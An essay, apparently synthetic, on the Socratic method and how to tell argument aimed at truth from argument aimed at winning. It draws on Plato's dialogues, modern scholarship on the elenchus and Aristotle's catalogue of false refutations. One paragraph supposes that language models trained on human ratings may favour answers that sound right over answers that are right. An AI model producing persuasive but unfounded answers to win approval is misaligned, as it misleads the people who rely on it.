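# The Socratic method and the use of reasoning to mislead: how to tell argument aimed at truth from argument aimed at winning

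## Socrates, the sophists and two kinds of argument that look alike

The Socratic method is a way of examining a belief by asking the person who holds it short questions and drawing conclusions from the answers. It is named after Socrates, an Athenian of the fifth century BCE who spent much of his life testing whether people knew what they thought they knew. Some of his contemporaries asked opponents similar questions to beat them in front of an audience. Someone arguing for truth wants to find out whether a claim is true and would accept losing, while someone arguing to win wants others to accept their side whether or not it is true. Philosophers since Plato, who as a young man knew Socrates, have tried to say how an onlooker could tell the two apart, which is difficult because the questions, and often the inferences, can be the same.

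Plato shows both kinds of argument in the *Euthydemus*, which W.R.M. Lamb translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1924). Two brothers, Euthydemus and Dionysodorus, say they can teach virtue, and Socrates asks them to prove it by persuading a boy, Cleinias, to pursue wisdom. Euthydemus first asks the boy which people learn, the wise or the ignorant. Cleinias blushes and looks to Socrates for help. Dionysodorus leans over, smiling, and whispers to Socrates that the boy will lose whichever way he answers.

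Cleinias says that the wise learn. Euthydemus gets him to agree that when he was learning from his schoolmasters he did not yet know what he was learning, and so was not wise but ignorant. Euthydemus concludes that the ignorant learn and that Cleinias was wrong, and the brothers' followers cheer. Before the boy can recover, Dionysodorus asks which pupils learned the piece when the writing-master dictated, and Cleinias has to say that the wise ones did, which reverses the conclusion. Euthydemus then asks whether people learn what they know or what they do not know. Cleinias says they learn what they do not know. Euthydemus replies that Cleinias knows all his letters and that a dictation consists of letters, so when he learns what the master dictates, he learns what he knows. Dionysodorus reverses this too, arguing that to learn is to receive knowledge, and nobody receives what he already has.

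Socrates then explains the trick to Cleinias. People say "learn" when someone with no knowledge of a matter acquires it. They also use the word, though "understand" is more usual, when someone who already has the knowledge applies it to something said or done. (The Greek verb *manthanein* covers both senses. English "learn" hardly does, so the trick looks cruder in translation than it was.) Euthydemus uses the first sense when he argues that the ignorant learn, and Dionysodorus uses the second when he argues that the wise do. When they turn to what people learn, each brother uses the other sense. Once the two senses are separated, Cleinias does not have to retract anything, because people who lack knowledge acquire it and people who know their letters understand a dictation. Socrates compares the brothers to pranksters who pull away a stool as someone is about to sit down, and adds that a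 person could master every such trick and be "not a whit the wiser" about how things are.

Socrates then questions Cleinias himself, to show the brothers what he had wanted from them. Everyone wishes to do well in life, and it seems that people do well by having good things, so they list some: wealth, health, good looks, good birth, courage, wisdom. But uneaten food benefits nobody, and a carpenter gains nothing from tools he never uses. Using a thing badly does more harm than leaving it alone. In carpentry, right use comes from knowledge, and Cleinias agrees that the same holds for wealth, health and the rest. When ignorance guides their use, these things are worse than their opposites, since a rich fool can do more damage than a poor one. Socrates concludes that wisdom alone is good in itself and that everyone should try to become as wise as possible, which Cleinias says he means to do.

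Socrates' manner clearly differs from the sophists'. He asks the boy whether courage and justice belong on the list of good things, since someone might dispute it. He takes back an item of his own, good fortune, because wisdom already covers it. He also points out that they have not yet settled whether anyone can teach wisdom.

But Socrates' reasoning has gaps. To show that wisdom includes good fortune, he observes that trained flute-players have the most success with flutes, and that anyone would rather go to war under a wise general or fall ill under a wise doctor. This does not show that the wise need no luck, since a pilot who knows everything about ships can still meet a storm. Socrates, who narrates the conversation, says only that he and Cleinias agreed on the point "somehow or other". When Cleinias volunteers that wisdom is teachable, Socrates thanks him for saving them a long inquiry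 and moves on. Cleinias mostly says yes to him, as he did to the brothers. Someone who read only the questions and answers, without the laughter and the whispering, would find two series of leading questions, each ending where the questioner wanted.

### Who Socrates and the sophists were

Socrates lived from 469 to 399 BCE and wrote nothing. He talked about courage, reverence and the state of people's souls with almost anyone he could persuade to join him in the marketplace and other public places. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates*, he insisted that he was not a teacher and always refused to take money for what he did. The Athenians tried and executed him for irreverence toward the gods and for corrupting the young.

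The sophists were professional teachers who travelled from city to city. In democratic Athens a man's success depended a good deal on how well he spoke in the Assembly and the law courts. The sophists taught public speaking and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011), the successful conduct of life. Several also taught other subjects, from astronomy to grammar. They had no common organisation or doctrine. Their fees could be large. Prodicus, who specialised in fine distinctions between words of similar meaning, charged fifty drachmas for his full course when a skilled craftsman earned one drachma a day. In one of Plato's dialogues, Hippias boasts that he earned more than 150 minas, or 15,000 drachmas, on a single visit to Sicily.

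Among other things, the sophists sold skill in argument for its own sake. Protagoras, the most famous of them, claimed that he could teach people to argue on any topic, and an ancient list of his works includes a handbook on eristic, which is argument by question and answer that aims at victory. Eristic contests drew crowds, even at the Olympic Games, where Hippias said he had never lost. Protagoras also promised to make the weaker argument the stronger. Aristotle condemned this slogan, but it need not have been a promise to cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man named Leon whom several eyewitnesses identify as a thief. If the defence shows that Leon has an identical twin who was nearby and is a known thief, it has made the weaker case the stronger without doing anything wrong.

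Almost nothing that the sophists wrote survives, and most of what we know about how Socrates differed from them comes from Plato, who was a party to the dispute. In 423 BCE the comic playwright Aristophanes staged the *Clouds*, in which a character named Socrates runs a school that teaches men, for a fee, to talk their way out of their debts. Plato has Socrates tell the jury at his trial that most of them grew up believing such things about him. To clear Socrates' name, Plato had to show that he and the sophists were different kinds of people. He portrayed the sophists largely as charlatans, though his Protagoras and Gorgias are formidable figures.

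The familiar meaning of "sophist" derives largely from Plato, according to Billings and Moore in *The Problem of the Sophists*. They trace the earliest surviving uses of *sophistēs* to poets, who apply it to poets and musicians without contempt. They also think there is an important case for counting Socrates as a sophist. "Eristic" was no more neutral a word. Chance (1992) notes in *Plato's Euthydemus* that Isocrates, a rival teacher, repeatedly applied the term to Plato himself. Scholars also disagree about whether the two brothers in the *Euthydemus* were real. Chance thinks that nobody can deny it, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as uncertain. The dialogue is therefore good evidence for how Plato distinguished the two kinds of argument, but much weaker evidence for how any actual sophist taught.

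Charging fees does not prove that the sophists argued to win, either. Plato repeatedly mocks their earnings, but *Wisdom for Sale?*, a study of the sophists and money, agrees with David Blank that he never has Socrates explicitly condemn them for taking payment. Most university teachers today are paid, and people don't infer from this that they argue to win.

### The dog and the wolf

Plato worried that the two kinds of argument were hard to tell apart. In his *Sophist*, in Harold North Fowler's 1921 translation, a visitor from the Greek city of Elea and a young man named Theaetetus try to define the sophist. Their fifth definition describes him as an athlete in contests of words, which fits Euthydemus and his brother well. Their sixth describes a different kind of person, who questions a man about things on which he thinks he is talking sense, sets his opinions side by side and shows that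 they contradict one another. The man becomes angry with himself and gentler towards others. The visitor compares the questioner to a doctor who clears an obstruction before giving food, because the questioner removes false confidence before anyone tries to teach.

This passage describes the elenchus, Socrates' cross-examination, which shows that a person's claim conflicts with other things the person believes. But the visitor is afraid to call those who practise it sophists, because that would do the sophists too much honour. Theaetetus replies that the description does look rather like a sophist. The visitor answers that a wolf also looks like a dog, though one is the wildest animal and the other the tamest, and that a careful person must guard above all against resemblances. Yet he keeps the name, calling the examiner's art "the true-born art of sophistry" or, in other translations, the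 sophistry of noble descent.

Scholars disagree about how much Plato meant to concede. Wagemans (2003), in *Philosophical Rhetoric and Sophistical Dialectic*, holds that eristic and the elenchus have the same structure and negative aim, since in both the questioner collects answers and derives from them a contradiction or the denial of what the answerer first said. He argues that they differ because only the rules of the elenchus let the answerer ask what a question means and require him to say what he believes. Later in the *Euthydemus*, for example, Dionysodorus argues that Socrates and his friends, who want Cleinias to become wise, want him to be no longer what he now is, and so want him dead. The trick would fail if someone could ask what "be" meant, and Wagemans points out that Dionysodorus grows angry when Socrates asks for a clarification.

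That difference is real, but it shows only when somebody asks, and Cleinias never did. He also said what he believed throughout, so a transcript of his defeat contains no breach of either rule. Leigh (2023) argues in *The Wolf and the Dog* that Plato regarded several of the likenesses as merely apparent, because the elenchus is constructive, bringing a person to notice beliefs that follow from what he already thinks but that he would not have affirmed at the start. This fits Socrates' conversation with Cleinias about wealth and tools, but it is harder to reconcile with the passages where Socrates argues as the brothers do. *Playful Philosophy and Serious Sophistry*, a doctoral thesis on the dialogue, finds that Socrates himself uses the eristic method for a time and that both sides use fallacies.

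Plato comes closest to a working rule in a passage of the *Meno* (Plato, trans. Lamb, 1924). Socrates has defined shape, which Lamb calls "figure", as the one thing that always accompanies colour. Meno objects that this doesn't help someone who does not know what colour is. Socrates says he would tell an eristic that he had made his statement, and that it was the eristic's business to refute it if it was wrong. But friends who want to talk something through, he says, should answer more gently and in a way better suited to dialectic, Plato's name for argument by question and answer under shared rules. A dialectical answer must be true and must also rest on points the other person acknowledges he knows. Socrates then starts again from something Meno does grasp, the idea of a limit.

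The rule requires more of an arguer than truth. The brothers do not clearly break it, because Cleinias had granted every step they took. But he did not understand what he was granting, and his assent did not reveal this.

### Terms for judging an argument

We can say exactly what went wrong using a few terms from logic. A premise is a statement that an argument starts from. In "It is Tuesday, so tomorrow is Wednesday", the premise is "It is Tuesday".

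An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "Every whale is a fish; the beluga is a whale; so the beluga is a fish" is valid, even though its first premise and conclusion are false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, as in "Every whale is a mammal; the beluga is a whale; so the beluga is a mammal."

A contradiction is a pair of statements in which one denies exactly what the other asserts, such as "The beluga is a mammal" and "The beluga is not a mammal". The visitor in the *Sophist* requires this exactness, saying that the opinions must conflict about the same things, in relation to the same things and in the same respect.

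A refutation is a valid argument from premises the answerer has granted to the denial of the answerer's claim. Euthydemus never produced one, because Cleinias' claim is true if "learn" means "understand", and Euthydemus reached the denial of a different claim, in which "learn" means "acquire". By the same standard, Socrates' argument that the wise need no luck also fails, because its conclusion does not follow from his examples. Checking the logic reveals a fault in both arguments but does not show whether either was made honestly, since someone who cares about the truth can make a mistake and someone who cares only about winning will use a sound argument if one is available.

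For this reason, many scholars have looked for the difference outside the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists (Ancient Greek)* says that method is unlikely to separate Socrates clearly from the sophists. It quotes the philosopher Alexander Nehamas, who holds that Socrates differed from them not in method "but in overall purpose". This is a plausible description of Socrates, but it is hard to use as a test because a listener hears the questions and has to guess the purpose.

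An arguer's purpose is even harder to guess when the arguer is a machine. A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is an AI system trained on text to produce text. Developers commonly train these models further on human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which makes them more likely to give answers that people rate highly. People may rate an answer highly because it is right or because it sounds right, much as the sophists' pupils, in Plato's account, paid for teachers who seemed wise. People also disagree about whether a language model has a purpose at all in the sense that Socrates had one. If an argument's form does not show whether it is aimed at truth or at winning, readers need another way to tell.

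## How to examine a belief by the Socratic method

The elenchus is the part of Socrates' practice that other people can most easily copy. Young Athenians did copy it, and Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, notes that Socrates put his prosecution down to the anger and embarrassment that resulted. It has four steps:

1. Ask a question and get an answer that the other person believes. Call it p.
2. Ask further questions until the person has also agreed to some other claims, q and r.
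3. Show that p, q and r cannot all be true.
4. Ask which of them should go.

The questioner usually proposes q and r but does not argue for them. They count only because the answerer accepts them.

Questioners easily skip the last step, and Socrates sometimes does. In Plato's *Protagoras* (1924), Protagoras says that wisdom and temperance (self-control) are different parts of virtue. He then grants that folly is the opposite of each, and that a thing has only one opposite. Socrates asks whether they should reject the statement about opposites or the one about wisdom and temperance. Protagoras unwillingly admits that the two conflict, but he has not chosen between them when Socrates concludes that wisdom and temperance must be the same. Socrates also never invites him to take back the claim that folly is the opposite of temperance, although it took a long run of questions to reach. A questioner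 who wants the truth should offer every premise for rejection, including their own beliefs.

### Laches on courage

Plato's *Laches* gives a short, clear example of the method. Two fathers want to know whether their sons should learn to fight in armour. Socrates suggests that they first find out what courage is. Laches, an Athenian general, thinks this is easy and answers that a courageous man stays at his post, faces the enemy and does not run away.

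Socrates agrees that such a man is courageous, but points out that Scythian horsemen fight while retreating, and that the Spartans at Plataea fell back and then turned on the Persians. People can also be brave at sea, in illness, in poverty and in politics. He wants to know what is the same in all these cases, and blames himself for not having asked clearly. To show the kind of answer he is after, he defines quickness as the power to get a great deal done in a little time, whether in running, speaking or learning. Laches tries again, and the elenchus begins:

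- p: Courage is endurance of the soul.
- q: Courage is always noble.
- r: Endurance joined with folly is harmful, and so not noble.

If courage is simply endurance, then foolish endurance is courage. It must then be noble, since courage is noble (q), but foolish endurance is not noble (r). Laches agrees that foolish endurance cannot be courage, and Socrates says that on Laches' account courage must then be wise endurance. "Apparently," says Laches. But the argument has shown only that the three claims conflict. "Courage is wise endurance" is a new claim that needs its own test.

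Socrates tests the claim that courage is wise endurance by asking what the endurance has to be wise about. A man who keeps spending money because he knows he will profit is not brave, Laches says, and neither is a doctor who firmly refuses a drink to a patient with inflamed lungs. Socrates then describes two soldiers. One holds out because he has calculated that help is coming and that he has the larger force and the better ground. The other holds out against him. Laches thinks the second man is braver, though his endurance is more foolish. He also thinks that someone who dives into a well without knowing how is braver than a skilled diver. Laches now counts some foolish endurance as courage, which contradicts what he agreed to earlier, and he says he no longer thinks their definition is correct.

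Laches' answers about the soldier and the diver are evidence against r. They suggest that he never really believed foolish endurance is always ignoble. The contradiction was real both times, but Laches may have given up the wrong claim, since he could have dropped r and kept his definition. A soldier who holds a hopeless position may be a poor calculator and still deserve admiration. Neither he nor Socrates raises this possibility, or asks whether "foolish" means the same thing for a reckless man as for an untrained diver.

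### The rules and the reasons for them

Socrates also sets rules for the exchange, most of them in Plato's *Gorgias* (1925). In that dialogue he talks with Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking, then with Polus, a younger teacher, and finally with Callicles, an Athenian who urges him to give up philosophy for politics.

Before Socrates presses Gorgias on something that surprises him, he says he would be glad to refute someone who said something untrue, and just as glad to have someone refute him. He thinks a false opinion on such matters is the greatest evil a person can suffer, so it is better to lose one's own than to relieve someone else of theirs. He proposes that they go on if Gorgias feels the same way, and stop if he doesn't. This is good to settle at the start, but a yes proves little. Gorgias says he does feel the same way, then wonders whether the audience might be tired.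 He continues after the audience applauds, when it would be shameful to refuse.

The answerer must also say what he believes. Later in Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles claims that pleasure and the good are the same. Socrates asks whether a man who spends his life scratching an itch lives happily, then moves on to more disgraceful pleasures. Callicles says he will stand by his claim to avoid contradicting himself. Socrates objects that Callicles cannot help him look for the truth if he speaks against his own convictions. The rule matters because a contradiction only troubles someone who believes both sides of it. Someone merely defending a position can drop any premise without losing anything, and nobody finds out what he thinks. For the same reason, Socrates won't let Protagoras answer "if you like". He says he wants to test the two of them, not an "if".

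Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher*, finds this insistence surprising, since a set of claims is inconsistent whether or not anyone believes it, and people often learn from examining claims they have not accepted. Gregory Vlastos began the modern debate about the method with his 1983 article "The Socratic Elenchus". According to *Socratic Philosophizing*, a survey of that debate, Vlastos explained the insistence by saying that Socrates was testing both how people ought to live and whether the person answering him was living that way.

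In a Socratic examination, only the answerer's agreement counts. Polus tries to show that wrongdoers can be happy by describing Archelaus, who murdered his way to the throne of Macedonia, and says that any Athenian would agree with him. Socrates replies that people refute one another this way in the law courts, where a man can lose because many respectable witnesses have lied about him. Socrates says he will have achieved nothing unless he can produce Polus himself as his one witness. When Polus laughs at him, Socrates remarks that laughing at a statement is another supposed refutation that doesn't disprove it. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, he also gives a practical reason for relying on agreement. If the two sides made speeches listing the advantages of justice and injustice, they would need judges to add up the points, whereas people who proceed by agreement can be both judges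 and advocates.

This rule keeps majority opinion from swaying the discussion, but two people who share a mistake will satisfy it by agreeing with each other, and on a question of fact an outside witness may know something that neither of them does. The rule suits questions such as whether wrongdoing makes a person wretched, where the crowd Polus appealed to had no better evidence than he did.

Finally, answers should be short, so that both people can see exactly what the answerer has agreed to. When Socrates asks Protagoras whether good things are those that benefit people, Protagoras gives a speech on how dung helps roots but ruins young shoots, and how oil is bad for plants but good for human hair. The audience applauds, but Socrates says he has a bad memory and cannot follow long answers. Alcibiades doesn't believe him and gives a better reason for short answers: some speakers draw out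 each answer until most of the audience has forgotten the question.

Protagoras objects that he would never have become famous if he had argued however his opponents demanded. He has a point, because whoever insists on short answers also controls which distinctions come up, and "good for what?" was a reasonable reply to the question. Socrates does not always keep his own answers short either. He makes a long speech to Polus, explains that Polus had not understood the short version, and offers him the same freedom if he needs it. So an answer should be as long as it needs to be clear, and a questioner who cuts off a relevant distinction breaks the spirit of the rule.

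### When Socrates lets people answer insincerely

In the *Republic*, Thrasymachus argues that injustice is a virtue and a kind of wisdom. Socrates says he must continue the argument as long as he believes Thrasymachus means what he says. Thrasymachus asks what difference it makes whether he believes his own claim, and Socrates answers that it makes none.

Benson argues that this is not a real exception. Socrates plans to attack the claim that injustice is a virtue by deriving its opposite from other things Thrasymachus accepts, and Thrasymachus has to sincerely believe only those premises. If he doesn't really believe that injustice is a virtue, Socrates has one less thing to prove.

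This works for that moment in the conversation, but not for what follows. Thrasymachus, annoyed that he may not make a speech, says that he will nod along as people do when old women tell stories. Socrates asks him not to answer against his own belief. Thrasymachus replies that he will do it "to please you", and Socrates carries on with the questions anyway. After that, the argument can still show that certain claims conflict, and a listener who believes the premises can learn from it. But it no longer shows what Thrasymachus believes, and it gives him no reason to change his mind.

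Despite this drawback, it is sometimes worth examining a claim that nobody present holds, provided people remember afterwards that nobody held it. Protagoras says he would be ashamed to admit that a man can be temperate in acting unjustly, though many people say so. Socrates agrees to examine the popular view with Protagoras answering for it, saying that he is mainly testing the argument.

### What a contradiction proves

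Even when everyone follows the rules, a conflict among the answerer's claims shows only that at least one of the claims is false, not which one. Vlastos called this the problem of the elenchus. Socrates often talks as if he had proved the answerer's original claim false, when he has only shown that it conflicts with premises he has not argued for.

Polus tells Socrates that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, but grants that doing wrong is "fouler", or more shameful. Socrates gets him to agree that one thing is fouler than another because it is more painful or more evil. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it, so it must be more evil, and therefore worse. When Socrates later asks whether he has proved his view, Polus says, "Apparently." Callicles then objects that Polus should never have granted that doing wrong is fouler. He says it is fouler only by convention, and that by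 nature suffering wrong is both fouler and worse. Callicles sees the same contradiction as Socrates but removes it by giving up a different claim.

Vlastos' solution was that Socrates relied on the strong assumption that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its denial. If that is right, Callicles can reject the premise that Socrates used to refute Polus, but Socrates can always find others. Socrates does seem to think something like this. He tells Polus that everyone, Polus included, really believes that doing wrong is worse than suffering it. He also warns Callicles that unless he can refute this view, he will be at odds with himself all his life.

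Vlastos added that Socrates took his own moral beliefs to be consistent, because years of argument had revealed no contradiction in them. Together the two assumptions imply that all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true. If one were false, he would also hold true beliefs that entailed its denial, and his beliefs would be inconsistent. Therefore, whenever Socrates believes the premises of an argument, they are true, and the claim that conflicts with them is false.

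The first assumption is very hard to support, and *Socratic Philosophizing* reports several objections to it. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith pointed out that questioning reveals only inconsistency, so Socrates could not have learned that the beliefs that survived were true, no matter how many people he examined. Richard Kraut doubted that Socrates could think he would always have another argument, however often an answerer demanded that he start again from new premises. In his reply to Kraut, Vlastos conceded that only the *Gorgias* offers any evidence that Socrates held the assumption.

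Potter (1993), in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, adds a difficulty for anyone using the method. Suppose a person has a false belief and only one true belief that contradicts it. On noticing the conflict, the person may reject the true belief and be left with beliefs that are consistent but partly false. Vlastos' assumption would rule this out only if it meant that nobody can ever lose the true beliefs they need, and it is hard to see why that should be so. People do seem to argue themselves out of sound moral beliefs because those beliefs clash with a theory they like.

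Kraut thought there was no special problem to solve, because every argument has premises for which it gives no reason, and Socrates can prove something by starting from premises that are true and plausible. This seems right about proof in general, but it helps only when the answerer finds the premises more plausible than the claim under attack, and Callicles did not.

Davidson agreed that the elenchus yields at most consistency. Since some of our beliefs are almost certainly false and we do not know which, he warned that making them consistent "may as easily reduce as increase our store of knowledge". Yet he thought that Plato, after trying other methods, returned late in life to something like the elenchus as a way to reach truth through consistency, a reading he credited Vlastos with inspiring. Davidson's own philosophy of language gave him a reason to find Vlastos' assumption attractive.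 He argued that we can make sense of what people say only by taking most of their beliefs to be true. If so, a false belief is surrounded by true ones, and there is a good chance that some will conflict with it.

Davidson's argument is a better reason than Socrates' record in debate because it doesn't depend on who has won, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A person's beliefs could be mostly true because most are about tables, weather and the way home, while their few beliefs about justice are badly wrong. Even if most of the beliefs that bear on a question are true, the person can still drop the wrong one when two conflict. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect that a long, wide-ranging examination will tend toward the truth, but Laches can't use it to decide which of his conflicting beliefs about endurance to give up.

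Benson avoids the problem by holding that Socrates never meant to show that p was false. He argues that Socrates requires only that the answerer believe a premise and be aware of believing it, and that he requires the same of p. The method therefore treats p and the premises as equally credible, so the conflict cannot count against p in particular. It does count against the answerer's claim to know the subject, since someone who knows what courage is would not contradict himself about it. Benson counts 34people who talk with Socrates in Plato's Socratic dialogues. Socrates examines 21 of them on some claim to wisdom, and none passes. Only seven come to accept their ignorance, including the slave boy whom Socrates questions about geometry in the *Meno*.

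Benson's view is the most modest of these. It fits the *Laches* well but the *Gorgias* less well. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates asks Polus whether he has not proved his own view true, and later says that reasons "of steel and adamant" hold his conclusions in place, though he adds at once that he does not know how the matter stands. Benson's view also relies on a demanding kind of knowledge. The philosopher Peter Geach objected that we know "heaps of things" without being able to define the terms we use, and Laches could surely recognize a brave soldier. Benson replies that Socrates wanted a stronger kind of knowledge. A modern questioner who catches someone in a contradiction should therefore conclude that the person has not yet worked out a consistent account, and should not infer that everything they said about the subject was ignorant.

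Some scholars think this debate wrongly assumes that Socrates had a single method. *Socratic Philosophizing* reports that Brickhouse and Smith came to deny that there is any such thing as "the elenchus". Michelle Carpenter and Ronald Polansky hold that Socrates varied his approach to suit the person and the setting, and that he sometimes refuted a proposed way of making a decision rather than a belief about virtue. Vlastos himself gave up the idea of a uniform method in his reply to Kraut. Benson accepts that Socrates does other things, such as telling myths and making speeches, but maintains that the pattern of question, premises and contradiction recurs too often to be an accident. Both sides seem partly right, since even in the few pages about courage Socrates not only derives contradictions but also offers counterexamples, supplies a model definition and suggests a repair. A learner can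 use the four steps even if Socrates did not always follow them.

### How far a contradiction should move someone

Benson treats p and the premises as equally credible, but people are usually surer of some claims than of others. Assigning numbers to their confidence shows what the method can do even though it cannot prove p false.

If three claims cannot all be true, then in any possible situation at most two of them are. The average number of true claims, with each situation weighted by its probability, therefore cannot be more than 2. That average equals the sum of the three probabilities, so:

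P(p) + P(q) + P(r) ≤ 2

Suppose the answerer gives p a probability of 0.6 and gives q and r, the premises they have already accepted, 0.9 each. The sum is 2.4, so these probabilities are inconsistent, even though the answerer isn't certain of anything. If q and r stay at 0.9, p must fall to 0.2 or less, because p can be true only if q or r is false. Each of those has a 0.1 chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 0.2.

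If Laches is 90% sure that courage is always noble and 90% sure that foolish endurance never is, he should be no more than 20% sure of his definition. But if thinking about the outnumbered soldier lowers his confidence in the claim about foolish endurance to 50%, his confidence in the definition can be as high as 60%. So which claim he should give up is an open question. If he had started out 90% sure of all three claims, the total would be 270%, and he would have to lower it by 70 percentage points. The arithmetic wouldn't determine which claims to lower, which is the situation Benson describes.

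The method also gets weaker as the number of premises grows. With six premises at 0.9 each, the ceiling on p is 0.6, so someone who began at 0.6 need not become less confident. With ten, the argument puts no limit on p. Ten premises would bring the ceiling down to 0.2 only if the answerer were 98% sure of each. An answerer who has said yes to a long series of fairly plausible questions, and then feels forced to accept something incredible, may be right to refuse. An answerer who is only 90% sure that p, q and r conflict can also add "these three claims conflict" as a fourth claim. The four cannot all be true, so their probabilities can sum to at most 3, and the ceiling on p rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

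This method brings people's beliefs into line with what they are most sure of, which is useful only if they are sure of the right things. Brickhouse and Smith saw the same risk in Socrates' practice. They thought his questioning showed people which moral beliefs they held most deeply and led them to give up the others, so it would make someone whose deepest beliefs were wrong a worse person. On their account, Socrates trusted that people's deepest moral beliefs are right, because those he questioned kept coming round to the same ones. But Plato wrote those conversations, so they are poor evidence of what people in general would say.

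### How the method fails

The calculation assumes that the answerer has reported his beliefs accurately. Shame is one reason he might not. Callicles says that Gorgias contradicted himself because he was ashamed to admit that he would not teach justice to a pupil who knew nothing of it, and that Polus did so because he was ashamed to deny that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. Socrates largely agrees. He tells Callicles that modesty made the other two contradict themselves in front of a large audience, and that he values Callicles's frankness.

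Someone who grants a premise out of shame tends to disown it later, in different company, or a bolder person disowns it for him, as Callicles did for Polus. The shame can show earlier, as when Protagoras says that he would be ashamed to admit something rather than that he thinks it false. A questioner who hears this should ask what the person would say in private. Shame can also do some good, and Brickhouse and Smith think Socrates hoped it would push people to change how they live. But embarrassment at having contradicted oneself is useful only if the conflicting beliefs are really one's own.

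The examination can also fail when a weak answerer believes every premise but loses because he misses an available reply. Charmides, a young man whom Socrates questions about temperance, eventually offers a definition he heard from someone else, and Benson doubts that he understands it. Refuting him does little to show that the definition is false. An answerer's weakness becomes clear when a better one saves the same claim by drawing a distinction. The questioner can check for it sooner by asking the answerer to explain in his own words why the claims conflict, and to look for a case in which one of the premises fails. If he can do neither, the questioner should argue the answerer's side for a while, or find someone who can.

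People also grant premises out of politeness, or because they want the conversation to end. Even Callicles, who is usually frank, ends up doing this. He first says he made some of his concessions in jest, then that he is agreeing to finish the argument and to please Gorgias. He gives a string of replies like "Be it so" before he refuses to go on, and Socrates has to answer his own questions. The sign is that an answerer who was objecting a few minutes ago now agrees to everything, asks for no clarification and seems not to mind where the argument is going. The best response is to stop and ask which of the recent answers he would defend, and to throw out the rest.

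## How to check a refutation for tricks of logic and language

Even an honest, attentive and unhurried answerer can lose to an argument that proves nothing. Plato's student Aristotle wrote a manual on how this happens, *On Sophistical Refutations*. He says that earlier teachers of eristic had their pupils memorize speeches and exchanges, which he compares to handing out shoes instead of teaching shoemaking. He wanted to explain why false refutations fool people, so that readers could deal with ones they had never met. His basic explanation is that we cannot bring the things we discuss into the conversation, so we use words in their place, as people use counters to do sums. There are more things than words, so one word often has to stand for several things, and experts can easily cheat someone who is clumsy with the counters.

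### What a refutation requires

Aristotle's definition of a refutation sets six conditions:

- The conclusion must deny the very thing the answerer asserted, and not merely contain the same word.
- It must also use the same word and not a synonym. If the claim was about a doublet, a conclusion about a cloak does not refute it until the answerer agrees that the two words mean the same.
- It must deny the claim in the same respect, relation, manner and time.
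- It must follow necessarily from the premises.
- The answerer must have granted those premises.
- The premises must not include the point at issue.

Two is double one but not double three, so "two is double" and "two is not double" can both be true. One thing can be double another in length but not in width, or double it today but not tomorrow.

### Thirteen ways of seeming to refute

Aristotle lists thirteen ways in which an argument can look like a refutation without being one. Six depend on the wording:

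1. Ambiguity: a word has two senses. "What is necessary is good, and some evils are necessary, so some evils are good" uses "necessary" first for what we need and then for what we can't avoid. The brothers' trick with "learn" is another of Aristotle's examples.
2. Amphiboly: the words are clear but the grammar allows two readings. "I wish that you the enemy may capture" leaves open who captures whom.
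3. Combination: the arguer joins words that belong apart. A seated man can walk, since he is able to get up, but he cannot walk-while-sitting.
4. Division: the arguer separates words that belong together. Five is two and three, so five is both even and odd.
5. Accent: two words differ only in how people pronounce them. An invalid needs a nurse, and an expired ticket is invalid, so the ticket needs a nurse. Aristotle notes that this is hard to do except in writing.
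6. Form of expression: two phrases look alike but refer to different sorts of thing. A man treads on what he walks through, and he walks through the whole day, so he treads on the day.

The other seven do not depend on the wording:

7. Accident: the arguer assumes that what is true of a thing under one description is true of it under every other. You know Coriscus, you do not know the man in the mask, and the man in the mask is Coriscus, so you both know and do not know the same man.
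8. Dropping a qualification: wealth is good, but it is not good for a fool who misuses it, so wealth is both good and not good.
9. Ignorance of what a refutation is: the conclusion only seems to deny the claim, as when someone proves that two is both double and not double.
10. Consequent: the arguer reverses an "if". Rain makes the ground wet, so wet ground shows that it has rained.
11. Begging the question: the arguer assumes what he has to prove. Someone who has to show that the soul is immortal starts from the premise that it never dies.
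12. False cause: the arguer derives an absurdity and blames a claim that played no part in it. In Aristotle's example, the absurdity comes from premises about life, death and perishing, but the arguer blames the claim that the soul and life are the same.
13. Many questions in one: "Are Coriscus and Callias at home, or are they out?" has no correct one-word answer if only one of them is at home.

Some of these tricks would fool nobody, and Aristotle says that most jokes depend on wording in the same way. But philosophers made the same mistakes in serious arguments. Melissus argued that whatever has come into being has a beginning, that the universe has not come into being, and that it therefore has no beginning. The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true, just as the fact that everyone with a fever is hot does not mean that a man without a fever is cool.

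In chapter 6 Aristotle argues that all thirteen are really cases of the ninth, because each breaks some part of the definition. With an ambiguous word, the conclusion denies what the answerer said but not what he meant. Dropping a qualification breaks the rule that the denial must be in the same respect, since "not good for a fool" denies only "good for a fool", not "good". In accident and consequent, the conclusion does not follow necessarily. A double question is not a single premise, so an answerer who says yes to it has not granted a premise. Begging the question uses the point at issue as a premise, and in false cause the absurdity does not result from the claim that the arguer rejects.

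If Aristotle is right, a reader can learn the definition of a refutation instead of thirteen fallacies. This works partly because the definition requires more than valid logic. "The soul never dies, so it is immortal" is valid, but Aristotle excludes it because it gives the answerer no independent reason to change his mind. He also counts valid reasoning as sophistical if it only appears to belong to the subject. His example is someone who denies that a walk after dinner is good for you because the philosopher Zeno had argued that nothing can move. Even if Zeno was right, that is not a medical argument.

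### A procedure for checking

Aristotle's definition can be turned into four steps:

1. Write out the answerer's claim and the questioner's conclusion in full, including for whom, when, how much and in what respect.
2. Ask whether both could be true. If they could, there is no refutation, however good the reasoning is.
3. Ask whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are, with each word keeping one sense throughout. Strike out any premise that merely restates the conclusion.
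4. Ask whether the premises are true, and whether the answerer granted them in the sense in which the argument uses them.

Checking the premises comes last because an answerer facing refutation is tempted to deny a true one. Aristotle advises drawing a distinction when the reasoning is faulty, and rejecting a premise only when the reasoning is good.

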